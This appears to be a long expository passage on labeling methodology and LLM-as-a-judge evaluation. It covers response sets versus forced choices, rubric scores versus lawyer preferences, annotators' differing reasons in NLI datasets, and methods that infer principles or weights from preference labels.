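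Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether a rule was violated, because a wrong accusation can harm someone, while a wrong description usually does not. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

The researchers also trained image and text classifiers on each type of label and tested them against direct verdicts on new items. Classifiers trained on the calculated labels were less accurate and more often reported violations where people had found none. On average, accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. A judge model that checks the shop's replies for each fault separately, and fails any reply with at least one, could be too harsh for the same reason.

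These results show that the question affects the label, but they don't identify any one person's rule. Each person answered only one type of question about a given code, so an average gap of 15 points could mean that everyone was slightly more lenient when giving verdicts or that a few people were much more lenient. Even the people who read the code had to decide for themselves how much sugar was "high", so two of them could have applied the same code with different cut-offs.

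### Guidelines that invite judgment and guidelines that restrict it

A developer can leave such cut-offs to the reviewers or fix them in the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguished these approaches, as Balagopalan and colleagues explain. Under descriptive guidelines, reviewers are free to apply their own beliefs, for example about what counts as hate speech, so that the developer can see how those beliefs vary. Under prescriptive guidelines, everyone is meant to apply the same belief, such as the definition in a platform's content policy. Röttger and colleagues also ran an experiment comparing the labels people gave under different instructions.

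Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for any question about whether a feature is present, however precisely the guidelines define that feature. They count both of Röttger's approaches as descriptive because neither asks whether a post violates a policy. The online shop could vary its questions in both ways.

| | Reviewer decides what "cold" means | Guidelines decide what "cold" means |
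|---|---|---|
| Question about a feature | Is this reply cold? | Does this reply lack an apology? |
| Question about a verdict | Cold replies fail. Does this one fail? | Replies without an apology fail. Does this one fail? |

The type of guideline affects what a disagreement means. If the shop defined "cold" as lacking an apology, a reviewer who labels an apologetic reply cold has either made a mistake or found a case that the definition handles badly. If the shop asked for the reviewer's own view, the same label may be a good answer, and merging it into a majority verdict would discard what the shop wanted to learn. Someone who reuses the labels later needs the original guidelines to know which situation applies.

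Later users can learn from prescriptive guidelines which rule the reviewers were supposed to follow, but they can't be sure that anyone followed it, because a reviewer who reacts to curtness may produce nearly the same labels as one who checks for apologies.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Guidelines can also leave a single reviewer with two defensible answers. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) identifies two causes. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little information to identify one interpretation, and vague if it does not make clear where to draw the line. Suppose the shop asks whether a reply is rude. "What a surprise, another refund request" could be sarcasm or a friendly joke with a regular customer, so the question is ambiguous without the earlier conversation. The question is vague for a reply that only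 skips the greeting, because the guidelines don't specify how curt a reply must be to count as rude.

Most labeling forms make the reviewer choose one answer, even when she considers more than one reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with a response set, in which the reviewer selects every rating she considers reasonable. A yes/no question has three possible response sets: only "yes", only "no", or both. A forced choice allows only the first two, so it can't show that a reviewer found both answers reasonable.

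For a given reply, let $a$ be the share of reviewers who accept only "yes", and let $c$ be the share who accept both answers. If a reviewer who accepts both picks "yes" with probability $f$ when she has to choose, and nobody makes errors, then the share of "yes" labels is

$$P(\text{yes}) = a + fc.$$

The labels give the total but not $a$, $f$ or $c$, so very different opinions can produce the same labels. In the table below, reviewers who accept both answers always pick "no" when they have to choose, so $f$ is 0.

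| Is this reply rude? | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "yes" | 30% | 30% |
| Accept only "no" | 70% | 30% |
| Accept both | 0% | 40% |
| Choose "yes" when forced | 30% | 30% |
| Include "yes" in the response set | 30% | 70% |

Recording the full split of votes instead of the majority would not distinguish the two replies, because both split 30 to 70. Yet most reviewers think it reasonable to call reply 2 rude, and most do not think so of reply 1. A shop that wants to withhold any reply that most reviewers think it reasonable to call rude would therefore withhold only reply 2.

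An earlier version of the study by Guerdan and colleagues gives the general form, which also allows for errors:

$$O_i = F_i E_i \theta_i^*.$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the distribution of response sets that reviewers would consistently give for item $i$ if they worked carefully. The matrix $E_i$ contains the probabilities that a lapse of attention turns one set into another, and $F_i$ contains the probabilities of choosing each rating from each set. The resulting distribution of forced choices is $O_i$. Recovering $\theta_i^*$ from $O_i$ requires extra information, such as how often someone who chose "yes" would also have accepted "no". The formula assumes that, on a given item, all reviewers have the same error rates and choose ratings from sets with the same probabilities. This makes the calculation manageable but hides differences between reviewers.

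These habits matter when a developer selects a judge model. Suppose a reviewer considers 20 replies clearly rude, 40 clearly not rude, and 40 open to either answer. When she has to choose, she answers "no" for all 40 open cases. Judge A gives the same response sets as she does but chooses "yes" in the open cases, so its forced choices match hers only 60 percent of the time. Judge B misses 10 of the 20 clearly rude replies and gives only "no" for every open case. Its forced choices match hers 90 percent of the time, so a developer using the usual test would select judge B. But if the shop wants to withhold every reply that she could reasonably call rude, judge A finds all 60 and judge B finds only 10.

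The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge selected using forced choices could perform up to 31 percent worse than one selected using response sets. In an example from the paper's software guide, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choices.

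According to the same guide, a team with an old dataset of forced choices can estimate the missing response sets reasonably well by collecting about 100 ratings in both formats. Without those ratings, it can check whether the ranking of judges changes under different assumptions about how many items have several reasonable ratings. For yes/no questions, response sets may be less work for reviewers, who no longer have to choose between two acceptable answers. Response sets may take longer when there are many options, and the guide recommends more research on this.

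A response set shows when a reviewer is in doubt, which a forced choice hides, but not why. If she selects both "pass" and "fail" for the refund reply, she may be unsure whether the 14-day deadline appears somewhere in the policy, or whether an invented deadline is serious enough to fail a reply. Looking up the policy would resolve only the first doubt. If she selects only "fail", we learn no more about her rule than we would from an ordinary label.

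### Rubric scores and preferences from the same lawyers

Reviewers can also score answers against a rubric or pick the better of two. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, compared these methods on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase or analyzing the weaknesses of a motion. The tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and legal experts had written a rubric for each one, with points for desirable elements and deductions for faults such as invented material.

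To get a standard of quality independent of both methods, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, with instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then alternated between the methods, scoring an answer from each level with the rubric on one task and comparing three such answers in pairs on the next.

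| | Rubric scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level answer came out ahead (ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when the lawyers' combined judgments put the three levels of a task in the intended order, and −1 when they reverse it. Preferences score so well on this measure because combining them cancels many individual departures from that order. Each pair of levels received an average of 17 votes per task. If each vote independently favors the higher level 67 percent of the time, the majority will favor it about 93 percent of the time. Additional rubric scores don't help in the same way if the rubric's criteria fail to separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on one criterion at a time,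 the two answers tied about three-quarters of the time.

How the criteria were combined mattered a great deal when a model did the scoring. GPT-5.4 gave the intermediate, good and excellent answers an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for desirable elements, which matches the intended order. But it also deducted an average of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. The excellent answers had a higher average than the intermediate ones on 37 percent of tasks with deductions and on 83 percent without them. For the human scores, removing deductions raised the figure only from 57 to 63 percent.

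The result in favor of preferences is hard to interpret because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the comparisons, so "prefer the better analysis" and "prefer the longer answer" predict almost the same labels.

To separate the two rules, Yang and colleagues made new pairs by keeping the excellent answer from an earlier comparison and having the model write a new lower-level answer. The excellent answer had been longer in the earlier comparison, but now the lower-level answer was longer by about the same amount. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent in the original comparisons.

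To estimate the effect of length, the researchers assumed that it helps the excellent answer as much when that answer is longer as it hurts when it is shorter. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ is the effect of everything else, then

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437.$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so length is associated with about 66 percent of the excellent answers' original advantage over an even split. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 43 to 94 percent. Part of the effect may be legitimate, because a longer legal memo can cover more exceptions and risks.

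Even the intended order may not match what experienced lawyers value. Lawyers with four to seven years of practice preferred the higher-level answer 74 percent of the time, but those with at least 20 years preferred it only 56 percent of the time. The senior group had just seven members, who may have cared more about brevity, spotted legal errors that others missed, or been less consistent. A preference label doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The rubric scores show where an answer gained and lost points, but other experts wrote the criteria, so the scores don't show how much weight the scoring lawyer would have given each one.

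## Datasets in which the same label has different reasons

When a senior lawyer prefers the shorter of two memos, we cannot tell from her label whether she valued brevity or spotted an error in the longer one. Several research teams have had labelers explain every label in writing, so that they can compare the reasons of people who reached the same verdict.

Most of these datasets use a task called natural language inference. An annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and takes the premise as true. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. The premise "a man is asleep on a train" entails "a man is on a train", contradicts "the man is running" and is neutral about "the man is going home".

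### Two arguments for one contradiction

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) includes an item about the seasons. In the premise, someone is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction, one because the premise is about winter, not summer, and the other because a person who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer. A third chose neutral, since people can complain about both seasons.

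On some other items, only one of the two arguments for contradiction would apply. For example, if the speaker were sick of winter because of a noisy neighbor, the seasons would still not match, but nothing would suggest that the speaker loves summer.

The item belongs to LiveNLI, a dataset of 122 sentence pairs with at least ten explanations each, written by 48 native English speakers. The annotators explained labels they had chosen themselves, whereas some older datasets had people explain a label they were given. Jiang and colleagues found that in 16 of the 122 items, about 13 percent, annotators chose the same label for very different reasons, meaning that their explanations focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions.

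*LiTEx* (2025) reports a much higher figure, 61 percent of 1,002 items. People had written three explanations per item for a label they were given, and a trained coder sorted each explanation into one of eight categories. The 61 percent are items whose explanations fell into more than one category.

| Category | What the explanation relies on |
|---|---|
| Coreference | Whether both sentences refer to the same person or thing |
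| Syntactic | A change in sentence structure that preserves the meaning |
| Semantic | Related word meanings, such as synonyms and opposites |
| Pragmatic | Something implied but not literally stated |
| Absence of mention | The premise neither supports nor contradicts a detail |
| Logical conflict | Two things cannot both be true, or a word such as "only" excludes one |
| Factual knowledge | Everyday facts, such as that fire is hot |
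| Inferential knowledge | Social norms, customs, or usual causes and effects |

LiveNLI has over three times as many explanations per item and still produced the lower figure, so these figures depend heavily on how a "different" reason is defined. The eight categories can separate explanations that most readers would consider equivalent. For example, "Tall and short are not the same" counts as semantic, but an explanation that a man can't be both at once counts as logical conflict.

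### How often people with the same label give the same kind of reason

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the eight categories to LiveNLI and to VariErr, the dataset that Weber-Genzel and colleagues built to separate valid disagreement from error. VariErr has 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators could each choose several labels for a pair, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose. A trained coder sorted more than 3,300 explanations from the two datasets.

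To compare labels with reasons, Hong and colleagues used annotations from VariErr's four annotators and the four LiveNLI annotators with the most items in common. They grouped the items by how the four labels split, then calculated the fraction of the six pairs of explanations for each item that shared a category. If three explanations share a category and the fourth has a different one, three of the six pairs match and the agreement is 0.5.

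| How the four labels split | VariErr: share of items | VariErr: category agreement | LiveNLI: share of items | LiveNLI: category agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 44% | 0.76 | 22% | 0.62 |
| Three and one | 29% | 0.60 | 35% | 0.56 |
| Two and two | 23% | 0.56 | 23% | 0.60 |
| Two, one and one | 4% | 0.50 | 20% | 0.54 |

Even when all four annotators gave the same label, 24 percent of the pairs of explanations in VariErr and 38 percent in LiveNLI contained two different kinds of reason. The annotators still agreed far more often than if each had picked categories at random at their usual rates, which would have produced an agreement of only about 0.23 in VariErr and 0.18 in LiveNLI.

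Some of the mismatches must come from inconsistent coding. A second coder sorted 100 explanations from each dataset and agreed with the main coder at a kappa of 0.79 for VariErr and 0.83 for LiveNLI, which implies that they chose different categories for about 16 and 13 percent of explanations. If the main coder was inconsistent to a similar degree, that inconsistency could account for up to two-thirds of the mismatches in VariErr but only about a third in LiveNLI. LiveNLI is therefore the better evidence, although its instructions asked for explanations that added new information, which may have encouraged variety.

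Hong and colleagues also measured how similar the explanations were in meaning, using a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. In LiveNLI, explanations were slightly more similar on items where the labels split two and two (55.3 out of 100) than on items where they split three and one (54.5). Category agreement was also higher on the evenly split items, although label agreement was lower. They tentatively conclude that similarity between explanations tracks the category of reason more closely than it tracks the label. The evidence is thin, since it depends on a difference of less than one point. In VariErr, similarity, category agreement and label agreement fall together. Explanations in the same category also tend to share phrases such as "not mentioned", which accounts for some of the link between category and similarity.

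Annotators who gave the same kind of reason were likely to give the same label, while those who gave the same label more often differed in their kind of reason. Some of this asymmetry is expected because there were eight categories of reason and only three labels, so annotators had more ways to differ in their reasons than in their labels.

### Four combinations of label and reason

When someone judges the same hypothesis twice, their label and their reason can each stay the same or change. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) counts how often each of the four combinations occurs. The study used 225 sentence pairs whose premises were photo captions. Five people judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photo, explaining their label each time. For 170 of the pairs, the photo changed how much the annotators disagreed or how their labels were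 divided. The researchers compared each person's two explanations for these pairs, 850 comparisons in all.

| Label | Reason | Example | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Neutral both times, because neither the caption nor the photo reveals the girl's age | 234 (27.5%) |
| Same | Different | Contradiction both times, first because the girl is playing and not learning a new program, then because her parents are not in the photo | 157 (18.5%) |
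| Different | Same | Neutral because "they could be in Colorado", then contradiction because there is no evidence that they are | 14 (1.6%) |
| Different | Different | Neutral because a balloon ride could be a city tour, then contradiction because the photo seems to rule that out | 414 (48.7%) |

The explanations in the other 31 comparisons were too short or vague to classify. A second coder checked 101 comparisons and agreed on 89 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.74.

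Among the comparisons with clear reasons and an unchanged label, 40 percent had different reasons. Each comparison involves one person and two sets of evidence, so this figure doesn't measure how often two reviewers of the same item would differ. The researchers also left out the 55 sentence pairs on which the labels stayed the same or changed unanimously. A person can also give a new reason while following the same rule. For example, someone who chooses "contradiction" whenever any detail is wrong will name whichever wrong detail appears in the caption or photo.

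In the rarest combination, the reasons match but the labels differ, so the explanations alone would not have shown the difference. The annotator in the Colorado example treated missing evidence as grounds for "neutral" the first time and "contradiction" the second. Hong and colleagues found the same combination between two people. The hypothesis was that an author's hunches about managing an agency were unrealistic. Both annotators objected that the premise did not say so, but one chose "neutral" and the other "contradiction". Similarly, a shop reviewer might fail a reply because "the policy doesn't mention this fee", but a colleague could notice the same fact and pass it.

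### Habits that persist within a reviewer

Annotators also differ in the kinds of reasons they usually give. On largely the same items, one of the four LiveNLI annotators relied on norms and typical causes in 54 percent of explanations, and another in 16 percent.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether a program could recognize VariErr's four annotators by such habits. They represented each label and its explanation as a list of numbers and removed the part that directly reflected the sentence pair. They then trained a classifier on half the items and had it identify who wrote the annotations on the other half. It was right about 57 percent of the time when given one annotation and 96 percent when given the average of 50, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

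As a further check, the researchers shuffled the annotators' names among the explanations for each item 5,000 times, which kept the explanations intact but broke their link to the people who wrote them. They examined 20 features of the writing, such as length, hedging and quotation. On average, the annotator's identity accounted for 3.9 percent of the variation in these features in the real data and 0.6 percent in the shuffled data.

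Reviewers can be recognizable from their notes without having distinctive rules. Two reviewers could apply the same rule while one writes long sentences full of "might" and the other writes "wrong number". Chen and colleagues removed what the 20 features could predict, and a classifier still identified the annotator for 98 percent of groups of 20 annotations. They interpret the remaining signal as a mixture of reasoning and writing habits. The representation also included the labels, and some annotators chose "neutral" more often than others. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analyzed VariErr statistically and found evidence of stable annotator tendencies, alongside item difficulty, momentary lapses and alignment between annotators.

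A team that stores reviewers' notes benefits from recording who wrote each one, because a reviewer's habit that is hard to see in a single note may be obvious in fifty.

### Differences between demographic groups

An earlier study, *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023), looked for differences between social groups. It analyzed answers from 744 people in six groups, which combined two age ranges (under 36 and over 37) with three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). Each person labeled about ten items and highlighted the words that supported the label. Some judged whether customer or movie reviews were positive or negative, and others answered common-sense questions.

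The researchers compared highlights only on the 522 items where all six groups chose the same label. On average, White annotators' highlights overlapped most with those of other groups. Young Black annotators' highlights overlapped least in the two review tasks, but not in the common-sense task.

Each item had only one person from each group, so the study can't show how much two members of the same group would have differed on it. The researchers also excluded people whose self-described ethnicity did not match their recruitment record. Many of them had been recruited as Latino but described themselves as White, and leaving them out may have made the groups look more distinct than they are.

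Highlights are also an incomplete record of a reason. In an example from *LiTEx*, two people highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top" to justify the same label. One meant that people don't usually wear the two together, while the other meant that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some annotators labeled hateful and others labeled merely offensive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between annotators' highlights was 0.59 when they chose different labels and 0.57 when they chose the same one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

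### Different reasons or parts of one rule

Two reviewers who fail the shop's refund reply with the notes "invented deadline" and "no apology" may follow different rules, or both may fail any reply with either fault and have mentioned only the one they noticed first. (Whether people report their real reasons at all is a separate problem.)

The studies treat overlapping explanations differently. Riedler and colleagues counted two explanations as the same if they relied on the same underlying consideration, however it was worded. The coder for Hong and colleagues had to pick the most prominent category, so an explanation with two parts could lose one of them. Jiang and colleagues allowed overlap. In one of their examples, the hypothesis was that a commentator had a large following because of his views on air strikes. One annotator chose neutral because both the size of the following and the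 reason for it were uncertain, while another also chose neutral but cited only the uncertainty about the reason.

VariErr, by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, comes closer to a test. At least a month after explaining their labels, its four annotators saw everyone's explanations without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. For 83 percent of the explanations, at least two of the other three annotators said yes. People therefore accepted most of one another's reasons, including some they had not given themselves. But someone can find a reason sensible without using it, and the 83 percent includes explanations that were nearly identical.

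In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators could mark differing answers as "orthogonal", meaning that both were correct. Their initial answers matched exactly for 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After the researchers counted orthogonal answers as agreement and corrected errors, the figure was at least 72 percent for every question. Much of the apparent disagreement came from annotators recording different parts of a view they shared.

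Having annotators label items with only one of the two features would be a more decisive test, but LiveNLI and VariErr include no follow-up items designed for this. They show that people who choose the same label often give different reasons, but they don't measure how often those people would disagree on the next case.

### From sentence pairs to AI answers

The percentages from language inference should not be applied directly to evaluations of AI systems. Jiang and colleagues chose 110 of LiveNLI's 122 items because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, and all of VariErr's items had already received at least two different labels. The eight categories also describe how a person reasons from one sentence to another. A reviewer of a chatbot's answer is more likely to name a criterion, such as accuracy or tone, and must also decide how much weight to give it.

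Some direct evidence comes from AI answers, though it is less systematic. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gave a chatbot's answer the same score for different reasons: the information was out of date, the answer was incomplete, or it was off topic. An engineer would need a different fix for each. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) lists 25 common reasons why people liked an AI response on a political issue, and uses a language model to match participants' written comments to them. One comment could match several reasons, so the 25 reasons are not necessarily 25 separate rules.

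In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared AI-written texts on several qualities and also chose an overall favorite. Two relied mainly on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave substantial weight to many qualities. For six of the seven, the quality that best matched their overall choice agreed with it at a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, so they were not choosing at random. Their disagreements often came from different priorities, such as valuing clear storytelling over emotional immediacy, rather than from one of them missing something.

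## Reconstructing the rule from labels alone

Most preference datasets contain only the overall choice, unlike the data from the study of AI-written texts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the scores on each criterion can't be recovered from the preference, even though the preference can be computed from the scores using a known rule. Researchers have nonetheless tried to infer rules from choices without asking the reviewers anything.

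### From preference labels to written principles

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles called a constitution and a language model judges answers by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start with labelled pairs of answers and look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce the labels. If $p_o$ stands for the original preferences and $p_M(c)$ for the preferences of model $M$ when it follows list $c$, the task is

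$$\max_c \; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ principles in } c,$$

where agreement is the share of pairs that get the same verdict. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model looks at one pair and its label and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for other pairs.
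2. **Cluster.** A second model turns each principle into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups the principles whose numbers are similar.
3. **Remove duplicates.** The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. **Test.** A language model applies every remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant". The program compares these votes with the labels.
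5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10 percent of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$.

A language model then reads the finished list and judges new pairs.

It is hard to tell how much of the model's success comes from the list. On AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, GPT-4o agreed with people about as well without a list as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. Without a list, GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed labels. With a list inferred from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66 percent on 65 new pairs, so the list must have carried information about the labels. Leaving out steps 4 and 5 lowered performance on every dataset in the comparison.

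A principle may match the labels even if no annotator followed it. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on two large preference datasets, and it matched about 57 percent of the labels where it applied. Few annotators set out to reward excess length. They may have wanted more information, which longer answers often contain. Findeis and colleagues say that they cannot show what caused the choices, and that several lists of principles may explain the same data equally well.

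### A list of principles is not yet a rule

An inferred list of principles, like a rubric that only names criteria, does not specify how to combine them. If the shop's list favors accuracy, brevity and apologies, a short, apologetic reply with an invented deadline meets two of the principles, while an accurate reply that is long and has no apology meets one. The first reply wins if the principles count equally, but loses if accuracy comes first.

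Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much depends on this missing step. They divided the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes a list of principles, an annotator votes on each pair according to each principle, and an executor turns the list or the votes into a verdict. In the original procedure, the executor is a language model that reads the whole list and settles conflicts in its own way.

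The experiments used AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena (members of the public comparing answers to their own questions) and PRISM (conversations about values, controversial issues and other topics). The researchers ran each dataset with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat. In each of the 18 combinations, they selected 30 principles using 520 or 800 labelled pairs, then tested five executors on 128 or 400 new pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

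| Executor | How it reaches a verdict | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | Counts the principles' votes | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | Follows the most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | Checks one principle after another | 58.0% | 62.3% |
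| Boosted trees | Combines many small trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |

Using the same original principles, the judge model and the majority vote agreed on only 73.4 percent of pairs. Each verdict picks one of two answers, so when they disagree, exactly one is right. The accuracies in the table imply that only the judge was right on about 15 percent of all pairs, and only the majority vote on about 11 percent. The judge's undisclosed way of settling conflicts was therefore slightly more accurate than the majority vote.

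The decision tree results raise a different difficulty, because fitting a small tree will tend to produce a priority rule even if the reviewers were doing something closer to counting. A fixed order of priority among 29 principles needs only 59 endpoints, but a tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote among them needs far more. The path to any endpoint that returns "A" must include at least 15 votes for A, which leaves at most 14 votes open, so the endpoint covers at most $2^{14}$ patterns of votes. Half of all patterns, $2^{28}$, have a majority for A, so the tree needs at least $2^{28}/2^{14} = 16{,}384$ endpoints for those alone.

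The meaning of a principle also varies with the model that applies it. Clifford and colleagues had all six models vote on the same pairs using the same principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they voted for the same answer 72.2 percent of the time with the original principles and 73.0 percent with the refined ones. When a model repeated the task, it agreed with its own earlier votes 80.5 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from inconsistency within each model, and about eight points come from differences between models. Without GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreement on the original principles rises to about 75 percent.

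Better models can follow a stated rule more faithfully, but they still have to supply their own when none is stated. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6.1-sol 200 pairs of answers, each pair in both orders. In every pair, one answer was better on some criteria and worse on others. The model never picked a winner when the instructions told it to withhold a verdict in such cases, but it picked one 44 percent of the time when they left the trade-off open. In two-thirds of the cases where it picked a winner, it did not state the priority it had used.

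### Different lists with equal accuracy

Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles themselves. Their refinement procedure tested each new candidate on up to 100 labelled pairs and dropped it early if it rarely applied or was often wrong. In most runs, if a candidate was right between 55 and 65 percent of the time, the discoverer rewrote it after seeing examples of its successes and failures. Many of the refined principles contain exceptions. One favors concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format", which settles a conflict that the original lists left to the executor.

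The refinement raised the judge model's accuracy by one point, which is within the margin of error. The majority vote gained about four points, and its agreement with the judge rose from 73.4 to 78.4 percent. A team can therefore use the majority vote, which it can inspect, without losing much accuracy, though the vote and the judge still disagree on more than a fifth of pairs.

Even a clear list with good accuracy may be only one of many that fit the labels about equally well. On PRISM, the original procedure produced one list with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and another with GPT-4o-mini. The lists reproduced 65.7 and 66.0 percent of the labels on new pairs, respectively. The DeepSeek list favors answers that show understanding of the user's concern, discuss relationships and stay in character. The GPT-4o-mini list favors answers that invite the user to say more, give practical advice on cash flow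 and avoid mentioning earlier recipe failures. Clifford and colleagues chose these two runs because their scores were close, so the example shows that different lists can score alike but not how often they do.

This can happen in several ways. Two principles may favor the same answers. For example, a reply that shows understanding of a concern may also invite the user to say more. Other principles apply so rarely that replacing them changes almost nothing. In the DeepSeek list for AlpacaEval, half of the 30 principles each applied to no more than about 2 of the 520 training pairs. When these principles applied, they were right 88 percent of the time on average in the training data but only 59 percent on new pairs, so many of them probably matched a few labels by luck. The judge model's own preferences can also compensate for whatever the list leaves out.

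For the same reasons, accuracy reveals little about the quality of individual criteria. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which infers criteria from preferences between multimodal outputs, reports 69.8 percent accuracy with one criterion, 70.2 percent with five, and 74.4 percent with twenty. The second to fifth criteria could have been quite different without much effect on the score. *PReMISE* (2026) recommends checking how often the criteria apply and whether they measure different things, because twenty criteria that apply to 3 percent of prompts, or that all measure the same quality, are a poor explanation whatever their accuracy.

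As another safeguard, *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) tests each proposed criterion against all of a user's past choices and discards those that fail, which removes patterns that fit only a few choices. But if invented claims and missing apologies always occur together in the user's history, criteria based on either one pass the test.

### Reasoning that ends in the right label

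A language model can also reconstruct an argument for each label instead of producing a general list. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave a model the original instructions for human raters and had it reason its way to a rating 16 times for each item. They kept only the first attempt that matched the human rating, which they call an inferred thinking trace.

The eight rating tasks included the complexity of short stories, the quality of student essays and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. The researchers measured agreement with people by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that also runs from −1 to 1. They trained a small model on the traces from DeepSeek-R1, and its average tau rose from 0.197 to 0.281. The same model trained only on the ratings scored 0.191, slightly below where it started.

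Zhang and colleagues had a language model summarize the traces into a more detailed codebook for commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. Average agreement with people across four such models rose from 0.316 to 0.361, and the models also agreed more with one another. The old codebook described a story of middling complexity as lacking "depth in certain areas", while the new one included instructions to look for characters, events and themes and to consider how well they fit together.

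Story engagement was an exception. Training on the DeepSeek-R1 traces reduced tau on that task from 0.275 to 0.048, although the rewritten codebook improved it. Zhang and colleagues suspect there were too few good examples to learn a consistent pattern.

These gains show that the traces are useful, but not that they match what the raters were thinking. Zhang and colleagues say that a trace ending in the human's rating is more likely, though not guaranteed, to resemble the human's reasoning. The filter checks only whether the final ratings match. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that picked ratings at random would match the human at least once in 16 attempts about 97 percent of the time. If a trace cites the missing apology as the reason to fail the shop's refund reply, it passes the filter even if the reviewer cared only about the invented deadline.

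A further experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers showed the model the human rating first, had it write an explanation afterwards, and then used these explanations to rewrite the codebook. On three tasks, tau was 0.330, 0.376 and 0.172, compared with 0.380, 0.370 and 0.188 for the original traces. Explanations written to justify a known answer therefore helped about as much as the original traces on two of the three tasks. In several of the datasets, the human rating was also the median of several people's ratings, so there was no single line of reasoning to recover.

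The poor result of training on ratings alone doesn't contradict this. The small model normally reasons before it answers, and training it to give only a rating removes that step. The traces restore the reasoning and add a larger model's knowledge of what makes a story complex, but everything they contain about these particular raters still comes from the ratings.

### Estimating how much each criterion matters

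If the criteria are already known, only their weights have to be found. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate perception from prioritization. Perception is how a judge compares two answers on qualities such as clarity or detail, and prioritization is how much each quality counts. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources and had 21 judge models compare the two answers in each pair, both overall and on 87 qualities.

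The judges often agreed on how two answers differed but disagreed on which was better. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 percent of the individual comparisons. This figure excludes two judges that were strongly affected by the order of the answers, and comparisons in which either judge reversed its answer when the order changed. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home exercise plans. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently rated the first more insightful. Agreement was lower on some of the qualities that mattered most, including factual accuracy at 64.2 percent.

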